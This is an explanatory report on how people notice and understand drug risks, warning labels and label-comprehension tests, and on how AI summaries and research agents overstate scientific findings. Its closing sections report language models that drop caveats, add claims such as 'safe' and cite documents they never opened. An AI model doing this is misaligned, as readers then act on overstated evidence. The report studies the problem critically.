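### Moving a risk from the page into a video

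Unlike viewers of a television commercial, visitors to a website choose what to read and in what order. *Testimonials and Informational Videos on Branded Prescription Drug Websites* (Sullivan, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) tested ten sites for two fictitious drugs on 1,070 people with acid reflux and 1,055 with high blood pressure. All the sites listed the drug's benefits and risks in text. Some also had a video, which played automatically and showed either a patient describing the drug's effects or an animation of how the drug worked.

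The researchers called a risk more prominent when the video mentioned it as well as the text. They compared videos that mentioned some of the risks with videos that mentioned none, and then tested recognition of four risks for each drug:

| Risk | Where the risk appeared in the more prominent version | Recognized, video without risks | Recognized, video with risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acid reflux drug** | | | |
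| Fractures | Video and text | 77.5% | 88.4% |
| Nausea | Video and text | 77.5% | 77.2% |
| Need for liver tests | Text, with a related hint in the video | 65.4% | 79.3% |
| Nursing mothers | Text only | 79.1% | 73.9% |
| **Blood-pressure drug** | | | |
| Diarrhea | Video and text | 66.6% | 86.9% |
| Salt intake | Video and text | 68.0% | 71.1% |
| Harm to a fetus | Text only | 69.3% | 58.7% |
| Angioedema (swelling under the skin) | Text only | 63.0% | 49.0% |

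Adding risks to the video made some of them much easier to recognize, but for the blood-pressure drug it made people worse at recognizing the risks the video left out. Recognition of diarrhea rose by 20 percentage points, while recognition of angioedema fell by 14. Angioedema can block the airway, so many viewers would have been better off if the video had helped them recognize it instead of diarrhea.

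Sullivan and colleagues suggest that viewers may skip the text because they assume the video covers all the risks. The mere presence of a video can have a similar effect. About 90% of people whose acid reflux site had no video recognized the warning for nursing mothers, compared with 80% of those who saw an animation and 74% of those who saw a video of a patient.

Similarly, if a chatbot puts one caveat in bold, readers may take it for the only one that matters and skim the rest. The website experiment makes this plausible, though a video draws attention more strongly than bold type.

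The videos affected memory more than opinions of the drugs. When the video included risks, people with acid reflux thought the side effects were more serious, and people with high blood pressure thought the drug was less effective. Neither group changed its intention to ask a doctor about the drug or look up more information.

### Which changes have repeated support

Speech with matching text has the best record. The Distraction Study confirmed earlier findings. The website experiment partly fits them, since recognition improved for two of the four risks that Sullivan's team added to the videos. Older research on advertisements and labels also supports larger text. In one experiment that Paquin and colleagues review, older adults remembered and understood less of a medicine label in seven-point type than in ten-point type, while younger adults did equally well with both.

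The evidence for shorter lists comes mainly from one experiment, though recall improved for all three drugs it tested. The evidence on distraction is mixed, and in the only one of these experiments that tested contrast, it had the opposite of the expected effect.

The reported effect sizes are mostly small. A common measure is *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation (how much individual scores vary). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Sullivan and colleagues report that adding risks to a video had effects of 0.14 to 0.29. Those values appear to come from test statistics that the survey weighting reduced, so they understate some of the gaps in raw percentages, such as the one for diarrhea. In Paquin's experiment, the average scores for memory and opinion in the table above differed by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations between small and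 large text, and viewers' ratings of how clear the text was differed by about half a standard deviation.

Even with large text, viewers of the Zarins commercial recalled an average of only 2.3 of the eight risks, although they answered the questionnaire immediately after about a minute of viewing. At home, people watch with other things going on and may not think about the drug until days later. There is even less evidence about social media, where *Consumer Engagement With Risk Information on Prescription Drug Social Media Pages* (Amoozegar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes research on how people use drug promotion as scarce.

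### Remembering a risk and deciding safely

A person can remember that a drug causes diarrhea and still not know whether to take it. In the eye-tracking study, viewers remembered less about the risks but did not judge the drug to be safer. In the website study, many people recognized more of the risks but did not change what they intended to do. Better memory may still help people later, such as when a doctor asks about existing conditions, but these experiments did not follow them long enough to find out.

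One commenter on the Distraction Study asked the FDA to measure how advertisements affect conversations between patients and doctors, and what patients understand after a consultation. The FDA replied that it already had enough evidence for its rule. That may be reasonable for a rule meant to help people notice and understand risks, but it leaves open whether clearer advertisements lead the right people to avoid a drug.

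Average opinions of a drug cannot show whether a warning puts off the right people, just as average trust in AI answers cannot show whether readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Zarins can make bones brittle, so people who already have weak bones have more reason to avoid it. If few viewers had weak bones and larger text put off only those viewers, the warning would have worked, but average interest in the drug would barely change.

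Drug advertisements also differ from AI answers because the law requires their risk statements to be true, so viewers who remember more of those statements are better informed. An AI answer can contain a false warning or a false reassurance, and larger type would probably make either easier to remember.

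## How well people understand warnings and labels, and how this is tested

The drug-advertising experiments mostly measured memory, which is one of several steps between seeing a warning and heeding it. Researchers who study warnings on tools, chemicals and medicine bottles have described the other steps. Regulators have also developed ways to test whether ordinary people can understand a product's label before the product goes on sale.

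### The stages of a warning

The psychologist Michael Wogalter and colleagues published the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, in 1999. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) explains that a warning starts with a source, such as a manufacturer, and travels through a channel, such as a printed label. The recipient then has to notice it, understand it, believe it, want to comply and do so. The process can stop at any stage, according to *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001).

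Consider an acid toilet cleaner that gives off chlorine gas when someone mixes it with bleach. The warning on the bottle can fail at each stage:

1. Attention: the warning is in small type on the back, among the ingredients, and the buyer never sees it.
2. Comprehension: he reads that he must not mix the cleaner with hypochlorites, but doesn't know that bleach is one.
3. Beliefs: he understands the warning, but he has mixed the two before without harm and thinks the manufacturer is being overcautious.
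4. Motivation: he believes the warning, but he has already poured bleach into the bowl and doesn't want to flush it and start again.
5. Behavior: he means to keep the two apart, but months later he forgets.

Wogalter and colleagues' review contains the most evidence on the first two stages. Large bold type, color, borders and symbols all make a warning easier to notice, and clutter around it makes people slower to find it. Position can matter even more. In one experiment, 98% of participants doing a task that involved a file cabinet noticed a warning on the cabinet. Studies disagree about whether a warning in a set of instructions should come before the steps or among them. Long warnings work better as lists than as paragraphs. For example, people found information faster when the symptoms of toxic shock syndrome were in a bulleted list.

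The wording of a warning can help with the later stages. Wogalter and colleagues recommend including a signal word such as "WARNING", the hazard, its consequences and an instruction. For the toilet cleaner, the warning might read, "WARNING. Gives off chlorine gas when mixed with bleach. The gas can cause severe lung injury. Never use with other cleaners." In several studies, people who read explicit consequences thought the product was more dangerous and intended to be more careful than people who read vague ones. These ratings show that readers became warier, which is useful only when the hazard is real.

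### Habituation

People may stop noticing a warning after seeing it many times. This decline in attention is called habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) adopts the theory that the brain forms a model of a warning at first sight and unconsciously compares later warnings with it, and that people pay less attention to those that match.

Vance's team first recorded people's brain activity and eye movements as they looked at computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell during each session and partly recovered overnight, but still declined over the week.

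A second experiment measured how people responded to warnings in ordinary life. For three weeks, 102 students used their own Android phones to install apps from a store the researchers had built. Each weekday they chose three apps out of ten to install and rank. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. About a third of these lists included a permission the researchers had told students never to accept, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. All the students had passed a quiz on these permissions, and they knew they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many risky apps.

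In one study, 55 students saw a permission warning that always looked the same, while 47 saw one that kept changing among 16 designs, half of them animated. Both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps at first. After three weeks, students with the fixed warning rejected 55%, compared with 76% for students with the changing one.

Poor comprehension probably doesn't explain this decline, because the students had passed the quiz. They also still cared about the risks. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6 out of 7 on average. The changing design prevented about two-thirds of the decline, so lapses of attention probably caused much of it. Some students may also have grown tired of looking for a safe app.

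The analysis covered only risky apps, so it does not show whether students who saw the changing warning also rejected more safe apps. If they did, part of the improvement came from general caution rather than a better ability to tell risky apps from safe ones.

How often people see a warning also affects whether they notice changes to it. Vance and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, in which people saw a dialog box at different frequencies before its text changed. Showing the box more often cut the share of people who noticed the change immediately by a factor of three. People who have stopped reading a familiar warning may therefore miss important new information in it.

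### Repeating an instruction and following it

Patients usually look for the dose on a medicine bottle, so inattention is less of a problem there, but some still misunderstand the label. In 2006 Terry Davis of Louisiana State University, Michael Wolf of Northwestern University and colleagues published a study of 395 patients at clinics for low-income people in three US cities. The researchers showed each patient five labeled prescription bottles and asked how they would take the medicine.

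Davis later presented the results at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Standardizing medication labels*. Overall, 46% of the patients misunderstood at least one label. Even among those with adequate literacy, 38% did.

The patients gave 374 wrong answers out of 1,975, or 19%. If errors had been independent and equally likely for everyone, about 65% of patients would have misread at least one of the five labels. The actual figure was lower because some patients made several mistakes. Patients who had low literacy or took many medicines were particularly likely to misunderstand the labels.

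For one bottle, the researchers also tested whether patients could apply what they had read. The instruction on the label was to take two tablets by mouth twice daily, or four a day. MDedge's *Literacy affects drug label reading* reported that 84% of patients could state the instruction correctly. 80% of patients with adequate literacy could correctly show how many tablets they would take in a day, compared with 63% of those with marginal literacy and 35% of those with low literacy.

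In the low-literacy group, 71% had stated the instruction correctly. So about half of the people who could repeat it could not work out the right number of pills. The most common mistake, Wolf said in Northwestern University's *Study Finds Many Patients Don’t Understand Their Prescription Medicine Labels* (2006), was to take two pills a day, which is half the intended dose.

Doctors and pharmacists sometimes check whether patients understand an instruction by asking them to repeat it. Wolf warned that this may miss mistakes, since a patient can repeat the words without understanding them. Similarly, a reader might accurately quote the correct dose from a chatbot's answer and still take the wrong amount.

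Wolf blamed awkward wording more than arithmetic. Davis presented a comparison of three ways to give the dose of glyburide, a diabetes drug:

| Instruction | School grade of the text | Understood, higher literacy | Understood, low literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 2 tablets by mouth twice daily | 6th | 71% | 33% |
| Take 2 pills in the morning and 2 pills in the evening | 7th | 92% | 76% |
| Take 2 pills by mouth at 8 am and 2 pills at 6 pm | 8th | 90% | 76% |

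The wording with the lowest reading grade was the least well understood. Readability formulas mostly measure the length of words and sentences, so "twice daily" scores well even though the reader has to work out when to take the pills and how many to take a day. The longer instructions leave less for the reader to work out.

Other evidence for explicit dose times is weaker. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions*, a systematic review, includes a pilot trial by McManus and colleagues (2018) in which 76 hospital patients sorted five drugs into a pill box with compartments for different times of day. Labels with explicit times made no statistically significant difference overall or among patients with limited health literacy, though a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate benefit. The labels did seem to help patients who said they found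 instructions hard to understand.

Even short warnings on medicine bottles can be hard to understand. Davis and colleagues tested how well patients understood the colored stickers that pharmacists put on bottles. "Take with food" is written at a first-grade level, but 16% of patients did not understand it. Only 8% understood a sticker that told them not to take dairy products, antacids or iron within an hour of the medicine.

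### The Drug Facts label

Part of the problem with prescription labels is that they vary. National pharmacy chains had developed 31 label styles by 2007. A study of 85 pharmacies, which Wolf described at the same workshop, found that labels emphasized the pharmacy's logo and prescription number over the information patients needed.

US companies have much less freedom with drugs that people buy without a prescription. Under section 201.66 of the FDA's regulations, the package must carry a panel with the title "Drug Facts". The headings come in a fixed order:

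1. Active ingredient
2. Purpose
3. Uses
4. Warnings
5. Directions
6. Other information
7. Inactive ingredients
8. Questions (optional)

The label lists warnings before the dose, so a shopper who reads a box of ibuprofen from the top sees the warning about blood thinners before learning how many tablets to take. Standard subheadings within the warnings separate people who should not use the drug from those who should ask a doctor first.

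The regulation also requires text to be at least six points high and headings to be at least eight points or two points larger than the text. The title must be the largest type on the panel. The FDA's sample layout, which FindLaw reproduces, has a 14-point title, eight-point headings in bold italics and six-point text, all in black on white. Square bullets mark the items, thick lines separate the headings, and a table gives the doses when there are three or more.

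A shopper who has learned to read one of these labels knows where to look on the next. But a rule that makes labels consistent can also preserve poor features, such as small type. Six points is only a twelfth of an inch, and older adults have struggled even with seven-point medicine labels.

Comparisons with other layouts favor designs like Drug Facts. FDA's *Brief Summary and Adequate Directions for Use* (2015) describes an experiment on the page of risk information in a magazine drug advertisement. People remembered more risks from a Drug Facts-style page than from a traditional layout rewritten in consumer-friendly language. A question-and-answer layout was no better than the traditional one. Kees, Paul and colleagues (2015) compared four designs for the leaflets that pharmacies hand out with prescriptions and found that an expanded Drug Facts design improved comprehension the most.

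The nonprescription drug label works less well when readers have to combine facts from different parts of it. For example, a parent may need to combine a child's weight, the time of the last dose and the daily maximum. Catlin and Brass (2018) identify this as one of the label's main limitations in *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*. They also note that a single fixed format is difficult to adapt for older people or those with low literacy.

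### Drug facts boxes

The Drug Facts label does not tell shoppers how well a drug works. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch of Dartmouth Medical School tested a table that does, called a drug facts box, in two randomized trials published in 2009. One trial concerned two heartburn drugs, and the other two drugs for heart disease, a statin and the blood thinner Plavix.

In each trial, some participants saw advertisements with the usual brief summary of risks, and others saw a drug facts box instead of the summary. According to KFF Health News' *Study Researches Ways of Getting Drug Information to Consumers*, the box showed the drug's benefits compared with a placebo and older treatments, and how often side effects occurred in clinical trials. It also listed alternative treatments and the year the FDA approved the drug, since a newer drug may have dangers doctors have not yet discovered.

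Unlike most experiments on drug advertisements, the heartburn trial tested whether people made better choices. The researchers asked which of the two drugs participants would choose for bothersome heartburn. One, a proton pump inhibitor, was clearly more effective. About 30% of people who saw the standard advertisements chose it, according to The Dartmouth's *Profs say fact boxes needed for drug ads* (2009). Of those who saw the boxes, 68% did, as Woloshin said in WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?*

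Absolute numbers in a table can help because they show the size of an effect. An advertisement for an invented drug might say that it "cuts heart attacks by a third" and "may cause muscle pain". A table could give the same trial results like this:

| Over five years | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Had a heart attack | 3 in 100 | 2 in 100 |
| Had severe muscle pain | 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 |

The drug prevents one heart attack and causes one case of severe muscle pain for every 100 people who take it, but "a third" makes the benefit sound large and "may" makes the harm sound small. "A third" would also be correct if heart attacks fell from 30 in 100 to 20 in 100, a benefit ten times as large. The table gives benefits and harms in the same units, so readers can compare them without converting numbers, guessing what "may" means, or remembering one number while they search a paragraph for the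 next. They still have to decide how much worse a heart attack is than severe muscle pain.

The placebo column in a drug facts box shows how much of an outcome is due to the drug. In the box Woloshin and Schwartz made for the sleeping pill Lunesta, people fell asleep in 30 minutes on average with the drug and 45 minutes with a placebo. Without the placebo figure, a reader might credit the drug with far more than a 15-minute improvement. Package leaflets that list side effects without a comparison can make a drug seem more harmful than it is, because some people would have had the same symptoms without it. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects*, a randomized survey, found that people understood this better from leaflets with a drug facts box than from standard leaflets.

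A box can also show that a drug has little benefit to weigh against its harms. Woloshin's *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reproduces one for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The drug's two main trials together showed no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning, and some patients had swelling or bleeding in the brain.

The heartburn trial does not prove that the table format caused the improvement, because the table also added facts about effectiveness that the standard advertisements lacked. A paragraph with the same numbers might have produced some of the gain. *Differences in Memory, Perceptions, and Preferences of Multimedia Consumer Medication Information* (Monkman, Kushniruk and colleagues, 2020) identifies a similar flaw in many leaflet studies, which compared a long original with a redesign that was also shorter.

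Monkman's team avoided that flaw by using the same words in three formats: plain text, text with images, and narration with images. They tested 36 people, mostly young and educated. Three-quarters liked text with images best, and participants rated it easiest to understand, but they remembered no more from it than from the other formats. So asking people which format is clearest is a poor substitute for testing what they learned.

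The FDA ran experiments after Congress asked whether drug advertisements should include a standard table of benefits and risks. The FDA's *Implementation of Section 3507 of the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* reports that percentages and absolute frequencies, such as 85 out of 100, helped people remember benefits and risks more accurately. Tables and bar charts were better than other visual aids for showing how well a drug worked. But adding numbers did not change people's opinion of the drug or their intention to take it.

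That seems to conflict with the large change in the Dartmouth trial. One likely reason for the difference is that its participants chose between two drugs, so they could compare the numbers directly. Someone who learns that a single drug helps 60 out of 100 people may not know whether that is good. Average intentions could also stay the same if the numbers encouraged some people and discouraged others.

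The FDA decided against requiring the table. Eight of its medical officers had tried to write tables for approved drugs, and found it difficult for drugs with several uses or many clinical trials. Someone has to choose which trial, outcome and group of patients to include. A precise number in a table could make weak or conflicting evidence look more certain than it is.

### Label comprehension studies

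The FDA expects companies that want to sell a drug without a prescription to show that people can understand its label. Companies usually do this with a label comprehension study, in which participants read the proposed label and answer questions about it. Participants can normally look at the label as they answer, because the study tests understanding rather than memory.

Many of the questions are short scenarios about someone else. An interviewer might say that Maria has a headache and takes warfarin, then ask whether she can use the product and why. To answer correctly, participants must find the relevant warning and apply it to her. This is harder than reading the warning aloud, just as counting out pills is harder than repeating a dose. Asking for the reason also helps identify people who guessed correctly.

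A good set of scenarios includes people who can safely use the drug. Otherwise, a participant who always said "she should ask a doctor" would get every question right without understanding the label.

The FDA's 2010 guidance on these studies advises companies to recruit enough people with low literacy to see how well they do. Overall results can hide their difficulties. Suppose 376 of 400 people (94%) answer a question correctly, and 100 of the 400 have low literacy. If 18 of the 24 wrong answers came from that group, 82% of people with low literacy answered correctly, compared with 98% of everyone else.

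The guidance also advises companies to decide in advance which messages matter most and how many people must understand each one. The threshold should be higher where a mistake could cause serious harm. Setting it beforehand prevents a company from lowering it after a disappointing result.

Companies often apply the threshold to the lower end of a confidence interval, because a sample may do better than the wider public by chance. One common method is the Wilson interval. If *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of participants, its lower end is:

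> [*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. Suppose the lower end must be at least 90%. If 370 of 400 people answer correctly, the share is 92.5%, but the lower end is (0.925 + 0.0048 − 0.0263) ÷ 1.0096, or about 89.5%, so the label fails. With 376 correct answers, or 94%, the lower end is about 91.2%, and the label passes. The label needs at least 372 correct answers to pass.

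The label in the first result could pass in a larger study. If 925 of 1,000 people answered correctly, the share would still be 92.5%, but the lower end of the confidence interval would rise to about 90.7%. The company would then have stronger evidence that more than 90% of people understand the label, even though the label would be no clearer.

A label can pass this test on every message even if fewer than 90% of people understand the whole label. If 95% of people understand each of a label's ten important messages, and the errors are independent, about 60% understand all ten. The true figure would probably be higher, because the same people tend to make several of the errors, as they did in Davis's study.

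### Package leaflets and warning symbols

The European Union requires companies to consult patients about the leaflet in a medicine's package. The usual method is a user test with 20 people, in two rounds of ten. An interviewer asks each person to find particular facts in the leaflet and explain them in their own words. The target is for 90% of people to find each fact, and for 90% of those to understand it. Multiplying the two gives 81%, so in practice at least 16 of the 20 people must both find and understand each fact.

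Twenty people are too few for a precise estimate. If 16 succeed, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The test is better at finding faults. If several people in the first round look for the dose in the wrong place, the company can move or rename the heading and see whether the next group does better. A US comprehension study with hundreds of participants gives a better estimate of how many people will understand the final label, but costs more to repeat after each change.

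According to Wogalter and colleagues' 2002 review, at least 85% of people tested must understand a warning symbol under the American ANSI standard, and at least 67% under the international ISO standard. The American standard also allows no more than 5% of answers to be critical confusions, in which someone takes a symbol to mean the opposite or something else that could lead to harm.

The limit matters because two symbols with the same score can differ greatly in danger. Suppose 86% of people understand each of two symbols. For the first, the other 14% say they don't know what it means, and might ask someone. For the second, the other 14% think it recommends the dangerous action. Only the first symbol passes the American test.

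Davis and colleagues found that patients misread a sticker telling them to swallow a pill whole and not to chew or crush it. The picture was meant to show a pill on its way to the stomach, but one patient thought it showed someone who had swallowed a nickel, and another saw a ghost. Those misreadings are probably harmless. But even with the words beside the picture, one patient understood the sticker as "chew it up so it will dissolve". Chewing some slow-release pills can release a day's dose at once.

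### From understanding to use

Comprehension tests don't measure whether people notice a label, because an interviewer hands it to participants and asks about it. At home, many people never look at the label; Wolf told the workshop that fewer than 10% of patients read the warning stickers on their medicine bottles.

Companies can test the later stages in two other kinds of study. In a self-selection study, participants read the label and decide whether the drug is suitable for them. The researchers then compare each decision with the person's medical history. They can count how many people wrongly chose the drug and how many wrongly rejected it, so the study directly tests discrimination. In an actual-use study, participants take the product home and use it as they normally would, while researchers record how much they take and when they stop.

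Studies of how well people understand a label are practical for medicines because a company can test one label and print it on millions of boxes, whereas an AI system writes a new answer each time.

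## What readers take away from an AI summary

An AI summary may leave out caveats stated in its source, and the reader then remembers only part of the summary. Leaving out a caveat changes the claim itself, and reformatting the summary can't restore the caveat. A better format can help if the caveat is there but the reader skips or forgets it.

### Broader conclusions than the source

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They used 200 abstracts, half from general science journals such as Nature and half from medical journals, and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a finding. Suppose a paper reports that 62% of the patients who took a drug slept longer:

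- The model can drop the number and describe a whole category: "The drug helps patients sleep." Linguists call such an unquantified statement a generic.
- It can switch from the past to the present tense. "Patients slept longer" becomes "patients sleep longer", which seems to apply beyond the people in the study.
- It can turn a description into a recommendation: "Doctors should consider the drug for patients who sleep badly."

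Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this sort. Nearly all the models produced more of them when they summarized the same abstracts:

| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, plain request | Same, when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
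| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Telling the model not to introduce inaccuracies made summaries worse for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may have worked like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, helped, but most people who use a chatbot through its website cannot change it.

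The Claude models' rates did not differ significantly from those of the original abstracts, but a real difference can easily go undetected in a sample of 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 40%, twice that of the abstracts.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the AI summaries of the 100 full articles with expert-written summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The Journal Watch summaries broadened the articles' conclusions no more than chance could explain. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. Odds differ from frequency, so if 40% of the human summaries had contained a broad conclusion, about 76% of the AI summaries would have. The comparison left out Claude, the most faithful model family in the test, and university press offices might have done worse than Journal Watch.

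These figures show how often a summary departs from its source, not how often it misleads readers. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Peters and Chin-Yee count this as an overgeneralization, which it strictly is, but the change of tense would harm few readers.

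### From a trial result to general advice

Their example of the diabetes drug dulaglutide is more serious. The trial enrolled young people with type 2 diabetes, some of them already on metformin or insulin. The researchers who ran it concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. The drug had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 summarized this by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in youths with type 2 diabetes.

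Each missing detail matters to some readers. A placebo comparison does not show that dulaglutide works better than metformin. A 26-week result does not establish what happens over the decades that a teenager may live with the disease. A family hoping the drug will also lower their son's weight would want to know that it didn't in this trial. The model also added the word "safe", which does not appear in the trial's concluding sentence.

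Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do about her son's diabetes, and the chatbot draws on that summary. It might reply, "Dulaglutide is a good choice for teenagers with type 2 diabetes." This reply is advice, and the parent cannot tell that it is based on a comparison with a placebo. Adding bold type, reordering the reply or shortening it would not make this clear.

The models sometimes turned a description of results into advice themselves. One abstract described its results as supporting the Mediterranean diet for people who already had heart disease, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that doctors and patients should consider it as "a preferred dietary approach". But this was the rarest of the three changes. Given a plain request, the four older models turned a description into a recommendation for 1.5% to 3% of the 200 abstracts, and removed a recommendation slightly more often. Bad advice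 probably arises more often when the reader, or another AI system, draws a practical conclusion from a generic statement.

### Research reports by newer systems

All ten of those models are now old. The closest newer test uses a different task, in which an AI agent searches the web and writes a long research report. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines such reports for "smoothing", in which a conclusion is stronger or broader than the cited documents can support.

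In Singha Roy and colleagues' method, a language model first picks out the report's main conclusions. For each one, a "support agent" searches the cited documents for evidence in favor, and a "skeptic agent" searches the same documents for evidence that limits or contradicts it. The system groups the findings by topic. A final model then rates the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), and a score of 3 or more counts as a material overstatement.

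By that standard, OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 overstated about a quarter of its conclusions across four sets of questions, Claude Opus 5.5 overstated 45% to 54%, and Gemini Deep Research overstated 85% to 93%. Severe overstatements, those with a score of 4 or 5, made up at most 3% of Sol's conclusions and at most 9% of Opus's, but 22% to 35% of Gemini's.

The ranking of systems is more reliable than the percentages. A person who scored 73 of the same conclusions found a material overstatement in only 62% of the cases the model had flagged. Two human scorers also disagreed with each other fairly often, though usually by a single point.

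Claude models were the most faithful in the 2025 test, but OpenAI's models did better than Claude in this one. The tasks differ too much to show whether either company's models improved or declined. Still, the 2025 results were little reason to expect the same ranking on research reports in 2026.

The type of question also seems to matter. An agent asked which of two methods looks more promising tends to pick one and leave out the qualifications that would weaken the case for it, so a reader who wants a clear recommendation is especially likely to get an overstated one.

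### Caveats that the system never read

One reason for the overstatement is that the agents opened few of the documents they cited. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search snippets, which for Luna had a median length of 585 characters, or about 100 words. These snippets are unlikely to include the limits of a result, which researchers usually discuss in the body of a paper.

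Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both systems the full text of the documents they had cited, or instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both:

| What the system received | Luna, conclusions overstated | Sonnet 5, conclusions overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

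Neither change alone reduced Luna's overstatements much, but together they removed more than half of them in both systems. The reports also became 30% to 40% longer, and the added length affects readers too.

An AI system may overstate the strength of a paper's findings even if it represents the abstract accurately. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) describes a test in which a language model rated the strength of each paper's main result from different parts of the text. In some fields, the model usually rated the result as stronger from the abstract than from the discussion. The test covered one model and a few journals from a single publisher.

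Abstracts may also be losing their caveats. *SciZoom* (2026), an analysis of machine-learning papers, reports that words such as "may", "suggest" and "possibly" became 22.8% less frequent in abstracts after language models came into use, falling from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words. Researchers' use of AI to polish their prose could explain the drop, although academic writing style also changes for other reasons. Even an accurate summary of an abstract that lacks caveats could still overstate how certain the findings are.

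### How lay readers take an unqualified finding

A doctor who reads that "statins reduce the risk of major heart problems" may mentally add "in the people studied, on average", but other readers are less likely to. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each conclusion was written as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely it applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people.

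Laypeople read generics more broadly than psychologists did, by 0.32 points, and more broadly than biomedical researchers did, by 0.48 points. When Peters and colleagues put the same questions to two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 rated the generics 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated them 0.53 points higher. Six percent of the human participants chose the generic as the best wording for a finding of medium size, compared with 52% of ChatGPT-5's responses. So a chatbot may favor the wording that its readers are most likely to take too broadly.

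Stating conclusions in the past tense may be an easy way to reduce overgeneralization. Across all groups, it lowered ratings of how widely a conclusion applied by 0.36 points and slightly raised the conclusion's credibility. Hedges lowered those ratings by about as much but made the conclusion less credible. Readers who want to know whether a treatment works may reasonably dislike "might" because, as one participant pointed out, no study is needed to conclude that something might be true.

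But the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than laypeople's, so it gives less help to the readers who need it most. The participants also rated single sentences and did not have to act on them, so the experiment does not show how often these differences would change a decision.

### Headlines and first lines

A summary may keep a qualification and still mislead the reader if its first line emphasizes something else. The clearest evidence comes from newspaper headlines. *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) tested headlines that were true but stressed a minor point in the article.

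Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes an experiment in which 51 Australian undergraduates read invented news stories about burglaries or deaths from natural disasters. Each story reported a small recent rise within a larger long-term fall. Half the students saw a headline that matched the main point, such as "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate", while the others saw a misleading one, such as "Number of Burglaries Going Up". Both groups read the same article text. On a memory test, students who saw the misleading headline scored 46%, compared with 58% for the rest.

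The students mainly forgot the facts that the headline had left out. They still drew sound conclusions from the factual stories, according to a New Yorker account of the research quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014). Apparently they noticed that the headline did not match the story and corrected for it. Ecker and colleagues do report that misleading headlines affected reasoning and intentions, which suggests that this effect came from the opinion pieces they also tested, where the headline did not affect memory.

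In a second experiment, 47 students read reports of crimes such as a financial scam, each with a photograph of someone involved. When the headline and opening paragraph were about the culprit, students thought less of the person in the photograph, even if that person was the victim or the prosecutor.

Ecker and colleagues offer two explanations. Readers fit the article into the interpretation its headline gives them, and they find it hard to revise a first impression in memory after the article contradicts it. Both explanations would apply to an AI answer that opens with "Yes, ibuprofen is safe for headaches" and qualifies this three sentences later. However, the experiments were small and did not use AI text. An answer that opened with its most important limit would use the same effect to help readers, as long as the limit applied to most of the people who asked.

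### Learning from a synthesis

People who search the web have to open several pages, compare them and decide what matters. An AI summary does that work for them. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, argue that this leaves readers with shallower knowledge, even when the core facts are the same. They ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. People who had learned about a topic from an AI summary reported shallower knowledge than those who had used web search, and adding web links to the summary did not remove the difference.

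Self-reports are weak evidence, because someone who has spent longer searching may feel better informed. Melumad and Yun therefore also had participants write advice on the topic, then showed it to 1,501 other people who did not know which method the writers had used. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), these readers found the advice from AI users less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

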